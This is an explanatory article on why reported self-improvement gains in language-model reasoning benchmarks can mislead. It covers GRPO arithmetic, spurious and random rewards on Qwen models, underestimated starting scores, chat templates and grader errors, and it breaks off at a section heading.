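# Why reported self-improvement gains in language models can mislead, and how to test them

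## What counts as self-improvement, and how a gain is measured

In language model research, self-improvement is training in which a model's own outputs supply the data, grades or weight updates it learns from. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) The case for it is that expert-written training material is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may teach a model little once it nears human level in a field. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it by two properties: the training loop runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, and each round builds on the outputs of the previous one. Their definition still allows teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside parts, as long as nobody has to step in once the loop is running.

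Many papers report that such a loop raised a model's score on a mathematics test. The score usually did rise, but that doesn't show that the model learned anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that depended on a coin flip. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so something other than the reward must have raised the score.

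### The loop

In a typical run, researchers first record the model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. The model then writes several answers to each question in a separate training set. A scoring rule marks the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. After one or more rounds of this, the researchers run the benchmark again and report the difference in score.

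Self-improvement can involve little outside help. In one run in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote eight solutions to each problem. The researchers treated the most common final answer as correct and fine-tuned the model only on the solutions that reached it. They did this for three rounds of 256 problems and used no answer key in training.

"Self-improvement" can also mean a model rereading its draft and fixing a mistake. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) puts this in a separate category because the improvement happens while the model is in use and its weights don't change. The dispute over gains is about training that changes the weights.

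Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from:

- A checker: a program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. STaR, a method from 2022, fine-tunes a model on those of its own solutions that reached the known answer.
- The model's own vote or confidence: TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) gives a reward of 1 to any answer that matches the model's most common one. Intuitor, which *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes alongside it, rewards confidence, measured as the distance between the model's next-word probabilities and a uniform spread.
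- The model as judge: it grades its own responses, and training favours the ones with high grades. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists this with voting and confidence as one family of self-generated rewards.
- Data the model writes: in SEAL, a model turns a passage of text into questions and answers, trains on them, and earns a reward according to how well the updated model then performs.

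A single system can combine several of these kinds of self-improvement. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and another solves them. A majority vote grades the answers, and the problem-writer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% sure. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead separates rewards that come from the model alone from rewards with some basis outside it. It puts SEAL in the second group because the text the model reads provides some check. This distinction is useful for judging a gain because a majority vote reflects only what the model already tends to answer, whether right or wrong.

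### RLVR and GRPO

Most experiments in this debate use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a question, and a program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback used a second model trained to predict people's preferences. RLVR replaces that model with the checking program.

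If a model always answers a question correctly, a reward of 1 for another correct answer gives no reason to change the model. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline to compare each reward with. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained an extra network to estimate the baseline, and that network was often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with those of the others.

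Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker rewards three of them. The advantage of an answer, meaning how much better it did than its group, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

- group mean = 3/8 = 0.375
- standard deviation = √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484
- each rewarded answer: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- each unrewarded answer: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

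(The standard deviation here uses the full group size as its divisor, as in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025).) The three positive advantages and the five negative ones add up to zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer, so training also reinforces a muddled step in the middle of a right answer.

If only one of the eight had earned a reward, its advantage would have been +2.65 and the others' −0.38, so rare successes have a large effect on training. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward checkers, that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker is correct.

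GRPO runs the same way whether the reward comes from a checker, a majority vote, a judge or a coin flip, because its arithmetic does not refer to the mathematics being solved. It therefore amplifies whatever the reward favours.

The advantages then feed into an objective that training tries to make as large as possible. In the notation of *DeepSeekMath*, lightly simplified:

J(θ) = average over answers i and their tokens t of [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ] − β · KL

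Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives token t of answer i, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. If the answer has a positive advantage, raising the token's probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.60. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.40. Clipping removes the incentive to go past these limits, but the probability can still do so. Clipping has an effect only when the trainer takes more than one step on the same batch of answers. *DeepSeekMath*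 took a single step, with 64 answers per question, but many later users of GRPO take several. Researchers now disagree about whether clipping can raise scores without an informative reward.

### The model at the start

A base model usually means a model that has only been through pre-training, the long first stage of learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. When judging a gain, the base model is the model as it was before self-improvement training began. In studies of mathematics, these are often the same model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-trained model "zero RL", and observe that studies of code and images more often start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

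A purely pre-trained model is an awkward baseline for measuring improvement. Yue and colleagues report that such models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses unless the prompt includes worked examples. A grader that looks for the final answer in a fixed place will therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

The usual starting point is Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 model family, especially its mathematics version. Shao and colleagues say researchers choose these models because anyone can download the weights and they do well on reasoning tasks. Strong initial performance helps a reinforcement-learning experiment because a model that never produces a right answer never earns a reward. Qwen2.5 then became the habitual choice because a new method has to be compared with the last one on the same model.

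The resulting literature is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The survey covers work on faulty rewards, not all work on self-improvement, but the two overlap heavily, and the overlap includes the voting methods. A quirk specific to Qwen could therefore affect almost all of the evidence.

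### The tests

MATH-500 is the most used test in this debate. It has 500 held-out problems from MATH, a 2021 collection of competition questions. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty (*TeamTR*, 2026).

The other common tests come from American school contests. The label "AMC" can refer to different sets of problems. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) uses 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions, while *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses 40 from the 2023 AMC 12 exams. Students with strong AMC results can go on to a harder contest, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It has two exams of 15 problems each year, so a year's test has only 30 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. The AIME 2024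 exams date from January and February of that year. The 2025 exams followed on February 6 and 12, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

Those dates matter because a model can't have memorized a problem written after its training data was collected. AIME 2025 came after the knowledge cutoff of every model that Shao and colleagues tested, while MATH is years older than all of them. The number of problems also matters, because a single problem changes the score by 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 3.3 on a year's AIME.

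Researchers mainly report two scores. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, careful studies average over several to get a steadier estimate of pass@1. Shao and colleagues use the average of eight attempts on AMC, but a single attempt on MATH-500. People sometimes confuse this kind of average with pass@k.

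Training can raise pass@1 far more than pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 2%, the expected pass@1 on that problem is 2% and the expected pass@128 is about 92%. If training raises p to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points but pass@128 rises by less than eight, because the model could already solve the problem nearly always within 128 tries.

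### Learning and elicitation

Most people would say that such a model became more reliable at something it could already do, rather than that it learned something new. This is usually called elicitation, which means using prompts or training to get a model to show an ability it already had.

It is hard to define precisely which capabilities a model already had before training. A language model gives some tiny probability to every possible string of text, so in a strict sense it could already produce every correct proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical boundary called accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and as creation if it adds new behaviours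 to the set. They accept that the boundary depends on the budget.

They also explain why the size of a gain can't settle the matter. When training maximizes reward while paying a price β for drifting from the base model, the best possible result has a simple form:

trained probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Say β is 0.1 and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The right answer's odds against the wrong one then go up by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A correct answer 10,000 times rarer than its wrong rival could overtake it, and the benchmark score could soar, with training having done nothing except reweight what was there. (Real runs fall short of this ideal. The model has to produce the rare answer during training before anything can reward it.)

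Xu and colleagues apply a similar distinction to each problem. A newly solved problem counts as "sharpened" if the base model had solved it at least once in a fixed number of tries, and as "expanded" if the base model had failed every time. They note that zero successes in 128 tries shows, with 95% confidence, only that the base model's success rate is below about 2.3%.

Researchers disagree about how much of RLVR's effect is elicitation. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that were absent before. Both use pass@k as evidence. Elicitation is useful either way, since users benefit from getting the right answer on the first try. But the dispute matters a great deal for the hope that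 self-improvement can keep going, because a loop that only elicits stops producing gains once the model reliably solves every problem it could already solve some of the time.

### What the subtraction hides

Nearly every headline claim in this field comes down to one line:

reported gain = score after − score before

A confound is a cause other than learning that could produce the same rise in score. Some confounds lower the baseline score, others raise the score after self-improvement, and a few affect both.

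A model's score before training is easy to underestimate. Shao and colleagues report a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 64.3% for the same model on the same problems, without further training. Differences in prompts, the chat template (the fixed text wrapped around a question when a model is used as an assistant) and the rules for extracting an answer can cause such gaps. Shao and colleagues' best run reached 78.5%, which is a gain of 29.1 points from their starting score but only 14.2 from the higher one. The smaller figure isn't a reliable measure of the gain either, since the final score might also change under the other setup. But a reader who sees only "+29.1" can't tell how much it depends on the starting score.

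The score after training can rise through elicitation, when training makes a useful behaviour more frequent, such as writing Python code in the middle of a solution. It can also rise because of the training algorithm itself, if the update rule favours answers the model was already likely to give and those happen to be right. In both cases the later score is genuine and users would benefit, but it would be a mistake to credit the reward or the self-improvement method with teaching the model something new.

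Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is trickier because it can raise the scores both before and after self-improvement training. If a model saw 100 of the 500 test questions in pre-training and recalls all 100 answers both times, contamination raises both scores by 20 points and leaves the gain unchanged. If it instead recalls 50 answers before and 90 after, 8 points of the reported gain come from memory. A contaminated test therefore doesn't always produce a false gain, but it does when training makes recall more reliable.

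A lenient judge that wrongly passes one bad answer in ten, whatever the answer looks like, also inflates the scores before and after training by similar amounts. The measured gain becomes misleading when training shifts the model's answers toward the kinds of bad answers the judge wrongly passes. This is a real risk if the same judge, or a similar one, also assigned the rewards during training.

Chance also affects the scores before and after training, and the difference between them is less certain than either score because it combines the errors of both. On a 30-question AIME, three lucky answers look like a ten-percentage-point improvement. Researchers also tend to save many versions of a model during training, and reporting the best one partly selects for a lucky score after training, while the score before training comes from a single attempt.

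## Training on random and wrong rewards

The coin-flip run was part of a larger experiment. Shao and colleagues wanted to know how bad a reward could get before training stopped working, so they kept the training recipe fixed and tried worse and worse rewards.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics questions with known answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions. The trainer split these 1,024 answers into eight batches and updated the weights after each batch, so that clipping could take effect. The researchers left out the KL penalty to remove one possible influence on the result. Each run took about a day on eight GPUs.

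### The five rewards

Every reward was either 1 or 0. Only the rule for giving it changed:

- Ground truth: an answer earns 1 if it matches the answer key.
- Majority vote: before training starts, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label for that question. During training, an answer earns 1 if it matches the label. The labels never change.
- Format: a response earns 1 if it contains at least one non-empty \boxed{} expression, the typesetting command that draws a box around an answer. What's in the box doesn't matter. The standard Qwen prompt asks the model for this box.
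- Random: every response earns 1 with probability 0.5, whatever it contains.
- Incorrect label: the researchers took the majority-vote labels, kept only the questions where the label was wrong, and gave 1 to answers that matched the wrong label.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 but the model most often answers 15. The ground-truth reward then goes to answers of 12, while the majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards both go to answers of 15. If the model most often answers 12, the majority vote is correct and the incorrect-label run leaves the question out. That run is therefore majority voting on only the questions where the majority is wrong. Its set of questions was smaller and probably harder, so the reward was not the only difference between the runs.

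### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

From its disputed starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, the model improved with all five rewards:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain in points | Share of the ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | 47% |

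Most of these rewards had a large effect within the first 50 steps, though the random reward took longer. The gains don't follow the amount of information in the reward. The format reward depends on what the model wrote, yet it produced a smaller gain than the random reward. That ordering may not be stable. Earlier figures in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post by the paper's co-author Nathan Lambert, showed a gain of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for the random reward.

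The model's answers were mostly right, but that doesn't explain why coin-flip rewards improved it. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so training raised the probability of the rewarded answers and lowered that of the unrewarded ones. Both sets were mostly right, so on average the two effects should cancel.

Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points with each. At 0.001, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a rewarded answer, so about one question in each batch of 64 affected the weights. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected.

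Incorrect labels need a different explanation from random rewards because they carry information, but they reward wrong answers. The researchers offer two guesses. First, many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the solutions that reach them may contain mostly sound reasoning. Second, a response must state a readable answer to match any label, so training on incorrect labels partly rewards format. But rewarding format alone gained only 13.8 points, so the second guess probably doesn't explain the full 24.1-point gain from incorrect labels.

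The results on AIME depend on the year. On AIME 2024, training with ground-truth rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, format rewards by 10.3, and incorrect and random rewards by 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, ground-truth rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With 30 questions and eight attempts at each, 4.5 points is about 11 more correct answers out of 240. Shao and colleagues warn that AIME differences below about two points may mean nothing.

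They explain the difference between the years by suggesting that the 2025 questions, which are newer than the models, are further from what Qwen learned in pre-training, so a spurious reward had less existing knowledge to bring out. Contamination of the older tests would produce the same pattern.

### Results on other models

The researchers repeated the experiment on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models, whose training data is public. Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500. Every reward except the random one clearly raised its score, including the incorrect labels. The largest gain was 34.4 points.

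Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards mostly failed. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points with ground-truth rewards, but no other reward helped it much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%. It gained at most a little over seven points, from informative rewards, and lost 11.5 points in the worst case. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, and models already trained with reinforcement learning barely changed under almost any reward.

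Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran the same kinds of reward independently. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, and got a similar split on MATH-500:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (from 40.8%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 32.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Majority vote | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Incorrect label | +16.2 | −6.1 |
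| Format | +14.5 | −1.0 |

They then tested the same two models on logic tasks, where the earlier difference between Qwen and Llama no longer held. On the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to need little prior knowledge, random rewards raised Qwen from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama from 60.4% to 69.2%. Incorrect labels also helped both models. On SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles where both models started at or near zero, ground-truth rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6%. Random rewards raised it to 10.2%, and incorrect labels lowered it to zero.

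Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect of these rewards depends on whether the model is already good at the task, which they measure by pass@k. Most, but not all, of their results fit this conclusion. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, even though it started with almost no skill there. They classed both models as strong on Counterfactual, another part of KOR-Bench, yet incorrect labels lowered both scores. Still, the claim that spurious rewards only work on Qwen is a fair summary of the mathematics results but not of the logic results.

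### Two published methods, run again

The same problem could affect methods already published as successes. Shao and colleagues reran two of them on ten models. TTRL, the voting method, trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. One-example reinforcement learning trains the model repeatedly on a single question with a correct answer.

Random and wrong rewards both improved the Qwen models. Training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, almost as much as training on the full set. These methods often produced no gain on other model families, with a few exceptions.

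Some of those failures could be due to the settings. The researchers used TTRL's original settings on every model, because tuning them for each one would have taken too many resources. For one-example training, they used the same question throughout, although the method's inventors had said that different models might need different questions. Their one-example run left Qwen2.5-7B at 54.8%, while the inventors' released version of the same model scores 71.2%. Shao and colleagues think the gap may come from leaving out a term in the training objective that keeps the model's answers varied. If that omission can lower Qwen's score by 16 points, a flat result on Llama is only weak evidence against the method.

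Wu and colleagues also tested both methods. In their runs, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.3 points and Llama's by 8.7, so it also worked outside Qwen. It did almost nothing for either model on SynLogic, which makes sense because a majority vote is no use as a label when nearly all the answers are wrong.

In their one-example experiments, training on a carefully selected question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 24.4 points, and training on a randomly picked one raised it by 17.9. Llama lost about two points with either. Training the same Qwen model on a whole dataset with random rewards had raised its score by 16.7 points, only slightly less than training on one randomly picked question with a correct answer.

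### What a gain on Qwen is evidence of

Majority voting is the only one of the five rewards that researchers use as a self-improvement method. It brought the model within two points of the score it reached when trained with an answer key, but random rewards brought it within eight. A 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a new self-generated reward therefore doesn't by itself show that the information in the reward contributed to the improvement.

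The comparison that matters is with the same training run and an uninformative reward. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, voting beat the random reward by 5.7 points on MATH-500, a much smaller number than 27.1. The same subtraction on Wu and colleagues' figures gives a more interesting result:

- Qwen2.5-7B: 28.6 − 16.7 = 11.9 points
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 5.2 − (−5.7) = 10.9 points

Voting's raw gain was more than five times as large on Qwen as on the other model, but its gain over the coin flip was about the same on both. This suggests that the votes carried real information in both cases, and that most of the difference in raw gains came from how each model responds to being trained at all. The calculation is rough and uses only a handful of scores. It also assumes that the coin flip's effect on a model would be just as large under a better reward, which nobody has established.

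Correct rewards still have a benefit in these results. Ground truth did best on MATH-500 for every model in the tables above, was clearly ahead on AIME 2025, and was the only reward that improved OLMo2-7B by much. The SynLogic result is the strongest evidence because the model had very little existing skill there for training to draw on. Its score rose 41.1 points with ground truth, compared with 1.3 with majority voting.

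The result also comes from fairly small training runs. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, took the result as strong support for the view that this kind of training mainly brings out behaviour the model already has. But he noted that academic projects use far less computing power than the leading companies do, and he expected much larger runs to teach models new behaviours.

### From an open question to a disputed answer

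The abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work, but Shao and colleagues conjectured that GRPO's clipping rule favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes code reasoning, which means writing Python as part of a solution without running it. When they turned clipping off, the random reward no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

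The February 2026 revision, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year, is much more definite. In its abstract, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation and present code reasoning as a case study of what clipping can amplify. They also say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In their summary for the conference, they recommend that future studies include spurious rewards as a control.

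The clipping argument fits the random reward best, because its derivation assumes that the reward is independent of the answer. Format and incorrect-label rewards depend on the answer, so clipping can't fully explain the gains from them.

Other researchers don't accept that clipping explains the gains, even for the random reward. Chen and colleagues often saw gains with clipping turned off, and argue that random marking does less damage to a model that is already right most of the time. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards under GRPO raised the score in one run and lowered it in another, while scores stayed flat under two algorithms that follow the reward more closely.

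Other papers attribute the gains to what the model saw in pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to contamination, because only accurate rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to changes inside the model that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

Much of the reported gain may also not have been real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results for the same models. *Spurious Rewards* is the first paper on their list of discrepancies.

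## Starting scores measured too low

A language model can solve a problem and still get no credit for it. The grading program has to find the answer in the response, read it and match it to the answer key, and any of those steps can fail. If they fail often before training and rarely afterwards, the score rises even if the model solves the same problems.

### How a right answer loses its mark

Many mathematics graders look for the final answer in \boxed{}, the same expression that triggered the format reward. A model that ends its solution with "so the total is 12" may score nothing, even if 12 is correct. Base models often lose marks this way.

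Scores can also be too low because test software stops the model after a set number of tokens, and an unfinished solution counts as wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* compared published evaluations with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When the researchers lowered the limit for three reasoning models, accuracy fell sharply.

The same study tested nine models at temperatures between 0 and 1. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into each choice of token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Published evaluations used values from 0 to 0.7, so two papers can report different scores for the same model because they ran it at different temperatures.

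The checker then has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that only compares text treats them as different. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of widely used checkers on rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

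Those rewrites were a stress test, so they overstate how many correct answers are lost in text that models actually write, but the losses there are still large enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and never accepted a wrong one. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Gupta and Joshi also report that changing only how the answer is extracted can move a score on MATH by up to 10 points.

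### How training repairs it

Assume a grader that never passes a wrong answer. Then:

measured score = share of problems solved × share of right answers the grader recognizes

Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems and the grader recognizes 75% of its right answers. The measured score is 52.5%. If training raises that share to 95% without teaching the model any mathematics, the score rises to 66.5%, and a paper could report the 14-point difference as a gain in reasoning.

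Reinforcement learning also repairs formatting when the reward is meant to measure correctness. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to a question, and 12 are correct but only nine of those are in a box. The nine earn 1, while the three correct answers without a box earn 0, the same as the four wrong ones, so training makes unboxed answers less likely. A correctness reward that depends on a box is therefore partly a format reward, and so is a reward based on a majority vote.

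A clearer instruction or a better parser might have done the same job without touching the weights.

### The audit of seven papers

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on the one-example method, and three papers on rewarding a model for its own confidence. They ran no new tests and took their reference scores for the untrained models from Qwen's official releases and from *A Sober Look*, which had tested many models in one standardized setup.

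The three researchers found that most of the papers reported a starting score well below the reference figure. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in the better-run test. The researchers suspected the causes already described, plus the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of these comparisons are not entirely fair, because Qwen's official figures come from prompts with worked examples, while some of the papers tested their trained models without any. They respond that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

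The size of a reported gain can depend heavily on the starting score. After training with a random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 70.8% on MATH-500. That is a gain of 21.4 points over the starting score of 49.4% reported by Shao and colleagues, but 6.5 points over the 64.3% reported in *A Sober Look*.

- With the lower starting score: 70.8 − 49.4 = 21.4 points
- With the higher starting score: 70.8 − 64.3 = 6.5 points

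About 70% of the gain disappears when it is measured from the higher starting score. Two other training projects, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, had reported similar scores for the same untrained model, 63.6% and 64.8%, as the auditors pointed out in a discussion of their work.

The result is starker for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Shao and colleagues' one-example run took the model from 41.6% to 54.8%, a 13-point gain. But *A Sober Look* measured the untrained model at 64.6%, ten points above their final score. The random-reward run in *Mirage or Method?* has the same problem. It took the same model from 40.8% to 57.5%, which is still seven points below the untrained score in *A Sober Look*.

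### Would a better test also raise the trained score?

One reader of the audit objected in the comments that the trained model might also score higher in the better setup. If that setup adds 15 points to both models' scores, the original gain is unchanged. The reader also found a starting score of 49% believable, because Qwen reported only 55.4% for the base model with four worked examples.

The authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset. They agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be ideal, but to their knowledge the trained weights weren't public. They fell back on a narrower question, whether training has improved reasoning if changing the test settings can raise accuracy. The reader came to think that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong, and the audit alone can't establish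 much more than that.

Other measurements make a flat 15-point bonus unlikely, though. *A Sober Look* tested three models that different teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. They scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4% in the setup where the untrained model scored 64.3%. Shao and colleagues' ground-truth run reached 78.5% in their own setup. Trained models therefore score about the same in both setups, while the untrained model does not. A flat bonus would lift the ground-truth run above 93%, well above the 82.9% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model.

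The comparison is indirect because the training runs are different. It also gives some evidence that reinforcement learning helps, since the three trained models still scored 12 to 15 points above a well-measured starting score.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran something closer to a direct test. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three different ways of presenting the question. One was the template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which describes a conversation where an assistant thinks before it answers. Another was Qwen's own template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. In the remaining runs the model saw the bare question. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

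| Presentation | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | about 40% | about 32 points |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | about 40% | about 16 points |
| No template | 33.1% | about 40% | about 7 points |

With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions finished at about the same level. A bad template lowered the starting score by up to 25 points but hardly affected the final one. So the reported gain for this model could be 7 points or 32, depending on the template, a detail many readers would skip.

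Liu and colleagues say that the template destroys an ability and training then rebuilds it. Their results with different training questions fit that account. With Qwen's template, training on grade-school problems gave the best final score, although these problems are much easier than the tests and can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics. The R1 template suited the model badly, so training had to rebuild more, and a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score than a broader set did.

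### Qwen with and without its chat template

Templates affect the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B even more. Liu and colleagues found that, before any training, the model scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with the R1 template, 50.6% with Qwen's template, 61.6% with four worked examples and 69.0% with the question alone.

It is odd for a model to do worse with its own template. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pre-trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so a question without a template resembles their training text. The team also tested whether various base models would answer such a question or merely continue it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template.

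*Reasoning or Memorization?* made the same comparison on MATH-500 for more models, using greedy decoding and then the average of 16 sampled answers:

| Model | Greedy, no template | Greedy, template | Sampled, no template | Sampled, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | 68.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | 66.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
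| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | 39.6% | 38.2% |

The decoding method changes the scores of the two Qwen base models by less than four points, but the template lowers them by 20 to 28. The template barely affects the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba did train on text in this template. Leaving the template out doesn't work for every model, though, as the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 1.6% on bare questions.

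*Reasoning or Memorization?* then repeated the training with correct, random and incorrect rewards. It compared each run with the untrained model's score without the template, rather than its score with the template. The apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely brought it to that no-template score of 72.2%. The paper interprets this as the model mostly adapting to the template. It also attributes the recovered score to memory of the test questions, but that needs separate evidence, because a model with real skill would also recover once it adapted to the template.

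Templates might also help explain why random rewards improved Llama so little. The template lowers the score of Llama's instruct model by only one to five points, so training has little to recover. Templates can't explain everything, since the same rewards eventually made Llama worse.

With all these measurements side by side, the gain from random rewards depends heavily on who measured the starting score:

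| Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score | Gain if random rewards end at 70.8% |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning or Memorization?*, template, sampled | 48.8% | 22.0 |
| Shao and colleagues, before training | 49.4% | 21.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, template, greedy | 50.6% | 20.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, four worked examples | 61.6% | 9.2 |
| *A Sober Look*, standardized setup | 64.3% | 6.5 |
| *Reasoning or Memorization?*, no template, sampled | 68.5% | 2.3 |
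| Liu and colleagues, no template, greedy | 69.0% | 1.8 |
| *Reasoning or Memorization?*, no template, greedy | 72.2% | −1.4 |

Even the two scores measured with greedy decoding and no template differ by three points, possibly because one team allowed 3,000 tokens per answer and the other allowed 4,096.

Missing boxes can't account for the whole difference. The format reward, given only for filling in the box, raised the model's score to just 63.2%, well below its score on questions without the template. The template probably makes the model reason worse as well as hiding some of its right answers. A low starting score also only partly explains the gains from random rewards. It explains why the model had so much to recover, but not how it recovered it, since random rewards are equally likely for boxed and unboxed answers.

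### A prompt made of placeholder text

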